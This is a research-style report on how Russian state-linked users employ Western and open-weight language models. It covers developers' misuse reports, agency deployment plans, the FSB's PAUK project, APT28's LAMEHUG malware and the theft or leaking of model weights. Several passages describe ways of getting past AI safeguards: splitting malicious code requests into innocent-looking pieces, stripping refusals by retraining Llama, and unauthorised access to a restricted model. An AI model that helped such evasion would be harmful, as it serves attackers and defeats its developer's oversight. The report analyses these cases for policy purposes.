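| Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Staff and contractors of state media | Claude | One Telegram post with about 2,000 views; at least one item on air | Its own detection systems |
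| Rybar | None named | ChatGPT | Top of Category Three; from 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | Not stated |
| "No Bell" | None named | ChatGPT | Low Category Four; about 3,000 followers for one Facebook page, almost none for three others | Lead from Meta |
| International Burke Institute | None named | ChatGPT | Low Category Three; generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Investigation of AI-written posts |

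Most of these audiences are small, and the larger ones existed before the users turned to AI. In the Rybar case, a single ChatGPT prompt produced seven short posts, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The one with over 150,000 views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with 57 views came from an account with 827. Since the posts came from the same prompt, OpenAI infers that the number of followers probably mattered more than the text. Six posts are a small sample, but the gap in views is very large and the number of followers is the obvious explanation. State broadcasters have the same advantage because they already have listeners and viewers.

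OpenAI's three cases also show why the grades are worth keeping separate. Someone who praises Russia from a Russian address may be acting on a state order, under a commercial contract or out of personal conviction. On OpenAI's evidence alone, none of the three groups counts as a state-linked user.

### Officials' everyday use

The Russian state's most common use may be much more ordinary, such as an official asking a chatbot to shorten a report or draft a letter. Igor Ashmanov warned about this kind of work at a December 2025 meeting of Putin's human rights council, as Sokolov recounts. According to TASS's *AI is double-edged sword*, Putin was answering Ashmanov's complaint about a lack of regulation when he called the issue important and very difficult, and said that something should be done but no one knew exactly what. His reply therefore doesn't settle whether officials were using Western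 models.

Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in November 2025 that the president does not use AI himself but that officials who work for him do, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says Vladimir Putin does not use AI himself* (2025). The model used has been reported for one task. TASS reports that GigaChat collected and processed the questions citizens sent in before Putin's live broadcast of 19 December 2025. Sberbank, a Russian bank, makes GigaChat, and a spokesman for "sovereign" AI would want to name a Russian model.

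The Russian security firm Solar analysed traffic from 150 client organisations and found that Russian companies sent 30 times as much sensitive information to public AI services in 2025 as in 2024 (www1.ru, 2026). ChatGPT received 46 per cent of the confidential files and instructions. Solar benefits when employers worry about leaks, and a thirtyfold rise is easier to reach from a low starting point. Even so, measured traffic is better evidence than a campaigner's warning, and it shows that a block on Russian accounts had not kept ChatGPT out of Russian offices.

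Russian civil servants probably behave much like these employees. The operator whose Defence Ministry-related data reached Claude through DeepSeek was no more careful. Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's reports on Rybar and the Burke Institute describe a Russian official doing routine paperwork, but this is weak evidence, because threat reports cover abuse, and using a model to shorten a memo breaks only the rule on supported regions. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reports similar use in China by accounts apparently linked to several government bodies, and judges that it was individual, not institutional. If Ashmanov is right, Russian officials probably use ChatGPT in the same way, on their own initiative and without telling anyone.

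### How far to trust the developers' reports

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies whose models the users abused. The companies hold the conversations and don't release them in full. They publish details such as web addresses, names of malicious programs and matching social media posts, which let outsiders check that an operation existed, but not what a user asked for or whether the company left out exchanges that would change how readers understand the case.

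The companies' reports also can't show how many Russian state-linked users there are, because they cover only users the companies caught and chose to write about. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks across all countries between February 2024 and October 2025, but that number depends on how hard OpenAI looked as well as on how much abuse there was.

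The published cases probably also favour users who revealed their ties to the state, because users who don't mention their employer are much harder to identify as state-linked. The buyer in Moscow named their job and used Claude to write to their director, and the drone team discussed its funding. A disciplined military unit that asked only general programming questions might look like any other customer.

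Both companies want things from governments, which can influence what they publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is an example, though it concerns China rather than Russia. It describes accounts that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Most of their posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, but it still called the campaign significant and described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI depends on that infrastructure and benefits if critics of data centres seem to be repeating Chinese propaganda. Anthropic lobbies for strict export controls, so it benefits from cases in which hostile states abuse American AI.

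However, the reports also include details that reflect poorly on the companies that published them. The drone team, the buyer in Moscow and the users who promoted the Burke Institute all got past the block on Russia, and in several cases the model's refusals failed too. Anthropic also varies its confidence. It is highly confident about the state media, calls its espionage findings "consistent with" the link to Midnight Blizzard, and says it cannot verify the drone team's funding. A company that wanted only to alarm its readers would have had little reason to call the drone team freelancers. The companies' policy interests are therefore a better reason to doubt their choice of cases, and words like "significant", than to doubt that the accounts existed and did roughly what the companies describe.

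Outside evidence supports some of the cases. The investigation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, whose work also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved, according to Anthropic. The "No Bell" investigation began with a lead from Meta, which removed the Facebook pages. Microsoft supports the account of the espionage. There is no comparable evidence for the drone swarm or the buyer in Moscow, the two cases that bear most directly on Russia's ability to make weapons.

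### How much the models added

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean what an attacker gains from AI in speed, scale and depth. Nobody has measured uplift in any of the Russian cases by comparing the work with the same work done without a model, so only partial substitutes for that comparison are available.

In the espionage case, Midnight Blizzard was already a capable intelligence operation before it started to use Claude. It has been tricking people into approving a hacker's login since August 2024, and Microsoft does not consider the version of the technique used in the hotel campaign fundamentally new. Claude probably let each operator handle more work, especially tedious tasks such as rewriting programs and sorting stolen mail. Anthropic argues that campaigns of this kind would previously have needed teams of skilled people, but it doesn't say how many people were behind GTG-20006, so the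 saving can't be calculated.

In an earlier case, which OpenAI described in October 2025, a Russian-speaking user apparently affiliated with a criminal group was developing malicious software with ChatGPT. The model refused openly harmful requests, so the user asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and presumably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that the user gained any capability that public sources could not have provided. ChatGPT did not run any of the tools, whereas Claude ran commands inside victims' networks for GTG-20006. Different companies wrote the two assessments about very different users, so they are not directly comparable. But a model that carries out part of an attack saves more labour than one that gives advice about it.

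The drone team may have gained more in relative terms, because an intelligence service can hire programmers, while a few freelancers would have struggled to write guidance, coordination and sensing software in a few months on their own. Anthropic notes, though, that the weapons developers in its report already had expertise in the hardware they were working with. The procurement manager's gain was fewer hours spent on spreadsheets and emails in foreign languages.

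The models saved staff time on propaganda but had little visible effect on audience size. Anthropic believes the state-media users produced output that would normally require a team of editors. But it cannot tell what share of the outlets' material passed through Claude, so even a large saving for one employee could be trivial for RT.

Much of this work would also have gone ahead with a different model. The "No Bell" user appears to have used Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT, and OpenAI found another operation, probably Russian, using ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video generators. The clearest example of substitution involves a user associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress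 report on the campaign, which had evidently started without its help. OpenAI found that the user's other reports to ChatGPT described operations that used Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines.

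## Open-weight models in Russian ministries, armed forces and security services

Threat reports rarely cover the use of downloaded weights, so the public evidence comes from planning documents, interviews with officials, outside researchers and one large leak. This evidence is patchy, but it includes cases of Russian state bodies choosing a foreign model and explaining why.

### From download to closed network

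An organisation that wants to use an open-weight model first downloads the weights, usually for free. Some licences forbid military use, but downloaders rarely face any identity check beyond filling in a form.

The next problem is memory. To answer at a useful speed, a machine normally has to hold all the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. Developers often publish each weight, which engineers also call a parameter, as a 16-bit number. A byte is eight bits, so:

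memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 2, needs 140 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB, so the model needs two of them. Some of the largest open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, have about a trillion parameters and would need 2,000 GB at the same precision.

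An organisation with less hardware can compress the model's weights through quantisation. A program divides the weights into small groups, finds the range of values in each group and rounds every weight to one of a few values within that range. Four bits per weight allow 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. The model usually loses little accuracy at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4.

| Bits per weight | 70 billion parameters | Enough hardware | 1 trillion parameters | Enough hardware |
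|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | Two H100 chips (160 GB) | 2,000 GB | Sixteen H200 chips in two servers (2,256 GB) |
| 8 | 70 GB | One H100 (80 GB) | 1,000 GB | Eight H200s in one server (1,128 GB) |
| 4 | 35 GB | Two gaming cards with 24 GB each (48 GB) | 500 GB | Eight H100s in one server (640 GB) |

These figures cover only the weights. The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing, and more for long documents or many simultaneous users, so the machines in the table that barely fit a model would serve only a few people. The largest models tend to use a fraction of their weights for each word (about 32 billion in Kimi K2), which saves computing but not memory, because the next word may need different weights. The Delta Computers machine with room for 20 H200s could hold a trillion-parameter model uncompressed, if its owner could buy the chips. Smaller models are enough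 for many office tasks. Sberbank's GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B has 10 billion parameters and fits on one gaming card.

The organisation may then train the model further on its own examples, such as letters from citizens paired with approved replies. Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. Another method needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

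Many organisations skip this training and instead connect the model to their documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the program does the same to the question, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. The organisation can add a new order to the collection the day it comes out, without changing the model's weights.

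Open-weight models can run on a network with no internet connection, because a technician can carry the weights in on a drive. Kirill Dyakov, a lawyer at the Russian company MWS AI, told RIA Novosti in March 2026 that state bodies could safely run and retrain Qwen or DeepSeek this way, whereas ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini send users' data abroad. He has a commercial interest, since his employer belongs to a group that sells a model built on Qwen, but he is right about where the data goes. A model on an isolated network has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies the documents.

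### What 55 agencies plan to use

In May 2026 Forbes Russia reviewed the 2026–2028 digital plans of 55 government bodies. According to a summary by the business site RB.ru, 40 of the bodies had not yet decided which models to use. Among those that had, Alibaba's Qwen was the most popular foreign model, and several plans named Meta's models.

| Agency | Foreign model | Planned use | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
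| Transport inspectorate (Rostransnadzor) | Qwen | Handling citizens' appeals | Quality, speed and server requirements; may switch to GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B |
| Alcohol and tobacco regulator | Qwen | Notices from firms starting to trade in alcohol | Only an example of a suitable model |
| Ministry of Industry and Trade | Qwen, among others | Work with documents | Research and comparison; Russian models for regular use |
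| Federal Road Agency | Unnamed | Recognising vehicles, even with hidden number plates | No ready-made Russian product |
| Ministry of Culture | Meta | Finding museum objects from pictures | None reported |
| Federal Medical-Biological Agency | Meta, alongside Russian models | Not stated | None reported |

The alcohol regulator added that its model must be free, freely distributable and able to run locally without outside services. These are close to the defining features of an open-weight model, and they exclude ChatGPT and Claude whether or not their makers accept Russian customers.

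These are plans, and an agency may name a model just to fill in a form. Roman Malyshkin, an analyst at the Russian firm Spikatel, told Forbes that agencies already run foreign models on their own servers, but he didn't say which agencies. Meta's place on the list is also weaker evidence of interest in its Llama language models than it seems, because finding a museum piece from a photograph is a job for an image model.

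Other agencies chose Russian products, some of which began as Chinese ones. The Justice Ministry plans to check standard documents with GigaChat, and the Foreign Ministry wants it for speech recognition and translation. The Finance Ministry is testing GigaChat and products from Yandex and the mobile operator MTS for answering citizens' letters.

### Russian models that started as Qwen

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, says in documentation quoted by bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) that it began training one model from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B-base instead of random numbers. It began its newer Alice AI model from the weights of Qwen3-235B, and estimates that full training took about a tenth as long as it would have from a random start, a large saving for a country short of chips.

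Rambler's *Зачем стране свои большие языковые модели и как устроены отечественные конкуренты ChatGPT* reports that Yandex changed most of the original parameters of the Qwen 2.5 model behind YandexGPT and trained it on large collections of Russian text. T-Bank similarly adapted Qwen 2.5 and then Qwen 3 for its T-Pro models, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and concluded that all but GigaChat were built on Qwen, including Cotype from MTS and BerryLM from the online retailer Wildberries.

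Accounts of how Sberbank built GigaChat differ. A Sberbank press release, reprinted in Mid-East.info's *Europe's largest open-source release*, describes two recent versions as "trained from scratch". The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that code from the Chinese company DeepSeek forms the basis of an earlier version, GigaChat MAX, and Novaya Gazeta reported that Sberbank's developers admitted drawing inspiration from DeepSeek V3. Most likely, Sberbank used DeepSeek's published design and code but trained its own weights from a random start, which would make these statements compatible. None of these reports shows that Sberbank began with another developer's weights.

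GigaChat's independence seems to have reduced its quality somewhat. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found that the open versions scored well below Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He thought the closed versions' scores were suspiciously high, such as 0.87 on a programming test where an open version got 0.378. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is hardly neutral, but Novaya Gazeta also found that GigaChat failed fairly basic tasks. The Russian state-media site Ukraina.ru says GigaChat3-10B-A1.8B beats Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5 at tasks in Russian, though it concedes that GigaChat is poor at programming. The claim could be true of routine official Russian, even if the model is weaker at everything else.

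Russian businesses also use foreign open-weight models under their original names. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), citing Kommersant, reports that Yandex's own models processed 54 per cent of the text on its cloud platform in the first half of 2026. Qwen processed 21.2 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5 per cent. OpenAI refuses to serve customers in Russia, but Yandex, the country's largest search company, can offer them GPT-OSS without OpenAI's permission.

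### What the 2026 law requires

The AI law that Putin signed in July 2026 could restrict some of this use. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, the law came into force on 1 September, with some provisions deferred until March 2027, and its criteria for a large foundation model include having at least a billion parameters. bne IntelliNews reports that a model counts as "sovereign" if a Russian company has developed and deployed it entirely by itself and keeps the data on servers in Russia. A "national" model may contain foreign components if they are open source.

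The second category seems designed for Yandex, but the company may not meet a draft definition. In August Kommersant reported criteria requiring the developer of a national model to be a Russian legal entity with exclusive rights to the training parameters, the architecture and the source code for training and running it. A company probably could not hold exclusive rights to an architecture that Alibaba published openly. Officials were still discussing the conditions with the industry and expected to adopt the rules in the autumn.

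The law also does not require every state body to stop using Qwen. In October Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that companies could generally choose which models to use, according to the Russian news agency Prime. He said the government would decide when critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas could use only sovereign or national models, and that there would be a transition period. Until the government decides, an agency with a Qwen server can probably keep using it.

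The government has also tried to create demand for Russian models. In May, CNews reported that Mishustin had told two ministries to work out guaranteed state purchases of GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI. The policy is meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, but the guarantee would cover a model that was built from Alibaba's weights.

### The Defence Ministry's language model

The Defence Ministry's system is the largest confirmed military deployment of a language model in Russia among those with public user numbers. In July 2026 Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin told the ministry's board that officials in its central command bodies were actively using a local reference system based on a large language model, RIA Novosti reported. By November more than 2,000 people in over 35 of these bodies had access, according to Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили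 более 2 тыс. человек*.

The ministry first experimented on an open network and then moved the system to a confidential one, where users are allowed to work with documents marked "for official use", a Russian label for restricted papers that are not state secrets. The system searches and summarises laws and regulations and drafts short briefings, using two commercial legal databases, Garant and Konsultant. The ministry is now building a RAG collection, which is to include military manuals and the orders of the minister and his deputies.

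A second tool uses several AI agents to process documents and tables and compile data from them. Inc. Russia reports that more than 1,400 people had access to it by 23 November.

The base model is not publicly known. None of these reports names it, and their description would fit GigaChat, a Yandex model, Qwen or Llama equally well. Inc. Russia refers to the ministry's "own" language model, but Russian companies also call their versions of Qwen their own. The system is very unlikely to use a foreign hosted service because it runs on a confidential network. The evidence establishes nothing more about the model, so it would be wrong to count this system as a case of Western AI in the Russian military.

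Outside research doesn't settle the matter either. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no public evidence of formal partnerships between large Russian technology companies and the Defence Ministry. According to its summary, Russian developers are adapting Mistral, Qwen and Llama for military use on closed premises. The detailed section on language models makes a weaker claim, that the military will "likely" draw on the same tools as civilians. It bases this largely on trends in the civilian job market, where start-ups and research groups choose open-weight models while large companies prefer GigaChat or YandexGPT. The forecast is sensible, but it doesn't document a particular military system.

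Some Russians would object to building on a foreign model. Ukraina.ru asserts that the defence industry can no longer use Llama or Mistral without an extremely deep audit and rewriting of the code, which would still allow the use of an audited copy. Dmitry Kornev, a military commentator, told RTVI that Western code would never be trusted to be safe. But he also doubted that Russia could do without it, since Western investment in AI is comparable to the Russian defence budget.

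CSIS found that Russian assessments placed the military's text-processing AI at an early experimental stage, with no certified system in use. The ministry has since progressed beyond that stage, perhaps by avoiding the usual certification. Shcherbinin told Kommersant that when existing rules don't yet allow general adoption of AI tools, the ministry can test them in "military-technical experiments", with limited users and a separate part of the network. He didn't say whether the language model began that way.

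The tool's military value so far is probably modest, because it helps officials in Moscow look up regulations. But according to CSIS, commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents when they plan and run operations. A version that worked reliably at field headquarters could speed up those operations, although there is no evidence that one exists.

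### PAUK, the security service's failed assistant

The intended base model is known for one system, PAUK (Russian for "spider"), which the Kazan software company Mikord was building for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In December 2025 hackers broke into Mikord and gave its documents to Get Lost, a group that helps Russians avoid conscription. Get Lost shared them with the investigative outlet IStories, which described PAUK in *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026).

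The formal customer was an FSB centre for information protection. It hired the Kvant Research Institute, which the FSB oversees, and Kvant hired Mikord. The likely user was the FSB's Second Service, which suppresses political opposition and has taken part in poisoning opposition politicians.

According to Meduza's *The Russian 'counterterrorism' unit behind Alexei Navalny's poisoning* (2026), PAUK was to have two networks. On the outer network, which had internet access, a program would collect news from a list of sites and channels, and a duty officer would choose items for a daily digest. The inner network, which would have no internet connection, would store the digests with material from the FSB's own databases, and officers could ask an AI assistant about them. The assistant's reply about a "person of interest" might include a date of birth, telephone number, car and number plate. An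 FSB supervisor expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later.

The system was to use Meta's Llama 2 to answer the questions and LlamaIndex, an American program for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to process the documents. Llama 2 was a strange choice, partly because it was trained overwhelmingly on English text. Meta had released it in July 2023 and had published two newer generations by the time the FSB centre and Kvant signed their contract on 30 May 2025. Russia had also designated Meta an extremist organisation.

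Mikord never delivered PAUK, according to *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026). In the autumn of 2025, about a year and a half after work began, a Mikord manager noted that the project was suspended. A source familiar with the project told IStories that the company had missed its deadline, and an IT specialist who reviewed the files suspected that the team lacked experience with language models.

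The files are good evidence that a contractor planned to use an American model for the FSB, even though IStories is a critic of the Kremlin and received them from hackers. They include military unit numbers, a street address and entries from an internal task tracker, and IStories also found the interface designs still publicly visible online. There is no evidence that an officer ever used the model. The weights were free and available throughout, so the project must have failed for a reason other than lack of access to them.

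The Second Service apparently already monitors the news with Kribrum. Igor Ashmanov, the entrepreneur who warned Putin about officials' use of Western models, helped to launch the product. IStories thinks PAUK was probably meant to replace Kribrum, so Ashmanov's campaign for digital sovereignty may have been partly commercial.

### Svod and software for the front

Press coverage of Russian military AI often mentions Svod, a system that Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced in August 2025. Shcherbinin described it to Kommersant as a set of linked digital services. It collects information from radars and other sensors, displays it on a map and lets units exchange target locations. Ordinary soldiers with a suitable device can log in. By September 2026 all six Russian force groupings were using it "to some extent".

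Svod is not publicly known to use a foreign base model, and neither Shcherbinin's interview nor the CSIS study describes a language model in it. Commanders still choose the weapon and give the order. CSIS could not establish whether Svod was a new system or a reworked version of an earlier one with unreliable data links.

Svod stores everything it collects, and Shcherbinin said that the ministry could later use the data to train military neural networks. He also told Kommersant that the ministry was testing other AI systems in combat. Systems of this type merge intelligence from several sources, suggest targets and can recommend which weapon to use. He compared them to products from the American companies Palantir and Anduril but didn't say which models the Russian systems contain.

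CSIS considers Russian military AI much more mature in recognising images and sounds than in handling text. Image recognition on drones can run on small specialised models that are largely unrelated to language models such as Llama or Qwen. A ban on publishing large language models would therefore not affect much of Russia's battlefield AI.

### Malware, propaganda and a Chinese precedent

Russian hackers and propagandists have also used open-weight models. In 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found an AI-powered program in emails sent from a hacked account. Its report *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* attributes the program with moderate confidence to APT28, also known as Forest Blizzard, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. If the attribution is correct, a Russian state body used the program.

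The program, LAMEHUG, sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model, through the American platform Hugging Face. According to MITRE, an American organisation that catalogues hacking techniques, the model returned one-line Windows commands, which the program ran to collect system information and documents. The attackers used a hosted copy of this open-weight model, which was practical because even at 4 bits per weight the model takes up 16 GB, far too much for an email attachment. Using a hosted copy also meant that Hugging Face could have cut them off. The model probably added little, since any competent programmer could write commands that list a computer's hardware or search its folders for Word files.

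The propaganda network CopyCop, which operates fake news sites, runs its models itself. Western researchers have connected its operator with Russian military intelligence, which puts the network at least in the loosest grade of state-linked users. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, identified two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b, retrained to refuse fewer requests, that CopyCop was likely using to write articles. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB and runs on a good gaming graphics card. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* presents these self-hosted models as new for CopyCop. With them, the network no longer depended on Western AI services, which could close its accounts.

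The best-known military example is an older Chinese one. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions on military subjects. They claimed it was about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4 but didn't explain how they had measured this. Reuters could not tell whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Meta replied that any use of its models by the army was unauthorised and broke its rules, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

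### Should developers publish weights at all?

Defenders of open release cite cheap access, privacy and the chance for outsiders to study how a model works. They also argue that withholding American weights would achieve little because Chinese ones are available, and the Russian evidence bears mainly on this argument. Qwen is the foreign model that Russian agencies name most, and the transport inspectorate's plan would be the same if Meta had never published Llama. Yandex, T-Bank and MTS all built on Qwen, and APT28 used it.

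Some Russian users still choose American weights. Some customers on Yandex's cloud picked GPT-OSS even though Qwen and DeepSeek were available, and CopyCop and Mikord chose Llama. Perhaps these models suited their tasks better, or their programmers were used to them. Either way, losing American weights would have inconvenienced these users but not seriously hindered them.

The strongest argument for limiting the release of open weights is that developers can't monitor or cut off people who run the models on their own servers. Anthropic was able to find the Russian drone team, read its requests and close its accounts. If the team had run a similar model on its own server, Anthropic could have done none of this, and the public might never have heard of the project. The CopyCop case shows that people who run a model themselves can also remove its refusals.

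The Russia Program argues that American policy has helped make Moscow less dependent on Washington and more dependent on Beijing, and that the United States will permanently lose one of its few remaining means of influence if it does nothing. This argument is plausible for hosted services and software that needs regular updates, but much weaker for downloaded weights, which keep working whatever Washington decides.

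The largest benefit to Russia in these cases is probably the computing that Yandex saved by starting from Qwen. American limits could not have prevented that. Alibaba or the Chinese government would have had to stop the publication of strong models. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian developers in general depend on Western and Chinese open weights to build applications and do not compete to build the strongest models.

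On this evidence, the case for limiting models like those already available is weak. A 10-billion-parameter model can sort letters and summarise regulations, and nobody can recall such models once they are published. The case is stronger for a model that is far ahead of any open one, particularly in hacking. GTG-20006 used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. With open weights, a group like that could do the same work, and no company could close its accounts. Delaying the release of such a model would help defenders only until somebody else published a comparable one, and open-weight models trail the leading ones by months. American export rules largely exempt published weights, so the decision to wait rests mostly with the developer.

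## Leaked and stolen model weights

A developer that does not publish its weights still has to stop other people from copying them. The press uses the word "leak" for three quite different failures. Someone who received the weights lawfully may share them beyond the licence, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. A hacker or an employee may steal weights the developer never released. Outsiders may also get into a hosted model without permission, as a small group did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. This last kind of access does not give them a copy of the weights, so the developer can end it by cancelling a password or key.

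### LLaMA and "miqu"

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers, officials and members of civil society, and approved applicants case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

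The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. No central server holds the file, so nobody can stop the sharing by shutting one down. Copies spread quickly, CyberScoop reported, and one user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta sent copyright takedown requests too late to recall the copies.

The second well-known leak began around 28 January 2024, when the user "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms 'leak' of new open source AI model*. An anonymous user posted the link on 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as the French company Mistral. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in users' first tests miqu-1-70b did as well as or better than Mixtral,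 which many people considered the best open-weight model at the time.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The file was a quantised copy, which made it easier to download and run. It carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leak but doesn't prevent anyone from using the file. The model's page on Hugging Face was still online when VentureBeat published its article.

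Both leaks soon lost most of their importance because Meta published comparable weights. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, less than five months after the LLaMA leak, and companies could use it commercially. Mistral had built miqu on Llama 2, so much of what leaked in January 2024 was already public, and Llama 3 followed that April. A ministry could then download a newer model of this kind from its developer. The value of leaked weights to a state therefore depends on how far ahead they are of the best published ones, and that lead tends to last only months.

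### Break-ins and insiders since 2025

A stolen frontier model would be a different matter during those months, partly because some of the developer's safeguards are not in the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document. Anthropic sells Fable 5 widely because separate programs block more dangerous uses of it than of Mythos 5, which the company reserves for invited partners. Because the weights are identical, a thief who copied Fable 5's would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic also has an unreleased model, "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than either.

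No company or government has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest incident in 2026 involved Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws. Members of a private Discord channel gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which draws on Bloomberg. One member worked as a contractor and had a login. Details from a data breach at the recruitment company Mercor helped the group guess where the model was online, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*. The group apparently used the model to build simple websites.

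Anthropic's August risk report probably describes the same incident, with some different details. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. But the company learned of the intrusion from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had apparently missed the unauthorised use of a model it considered dangerous.

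Insiders have stolen other AI secrets for foreign benefit. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets on behalf of China. Ding took more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The documents did not include a model, but they would help someone build a data centre for training models.

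In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to intercept conversations, as the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced. They allege that the engineer hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge does not concern model weights, and no court has yet tested the allegation.

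*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, points out that know-how about building models is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A short conversation, a recorder in a meeting room or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. Weights are easier to guard in one respect, because they are a single very large file. But know-how only helps a state that can afford to train its own model, while stolen weights remove the need for training.

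### Whether Russia has a closed model's weights

No public evidence shows that Russia has obtained the weights of a closed frontier model, but a careful theft would leave few traces. An intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek notes, so the developer would find nothing missing. The public knows about the LLaMA and miqu leaks because the leakers wanted everyone to have the weights, whereas an intelligence service would want to keep its theft secret.

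A developer can also be missing records it believes it is keeping, as happened at Anthropic in an incident that did not involve stolen weights. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting switched off the company's biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 outside contractors, along with the log of what the filters would have caught.

A company that discovered a theft might tell only the authorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company reports incidents to authorities where the law requires it, including under Californian and European rules. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed American rules that would class any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A report to a regulator doesn't have to become public, and a government investigating Russian spies would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

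There is some indirect evidence that Russia's SVR intelligence service doesn't have a comparable model on its own machines. The espionage group that Anthropic connected with the SVR used hosted Claude models, where the company could read its requests. The group would have had little reason to take that risk if the service could run a comparable model itself. Perhaps a different Russian unit holds stolen weights and doesn't share them. That unit would also need suitable hardware, though one fully equipped Delta Computers machine might be enough.

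Russian agencies are therefore unlikely to be using a stolen frontier model widely, since the ministries' plans and the hackers' habits would probably look different if they were. The evidence can't rule out a single undetected theft.

### How developers guard the file

The usual yardstick for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

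| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading states' cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

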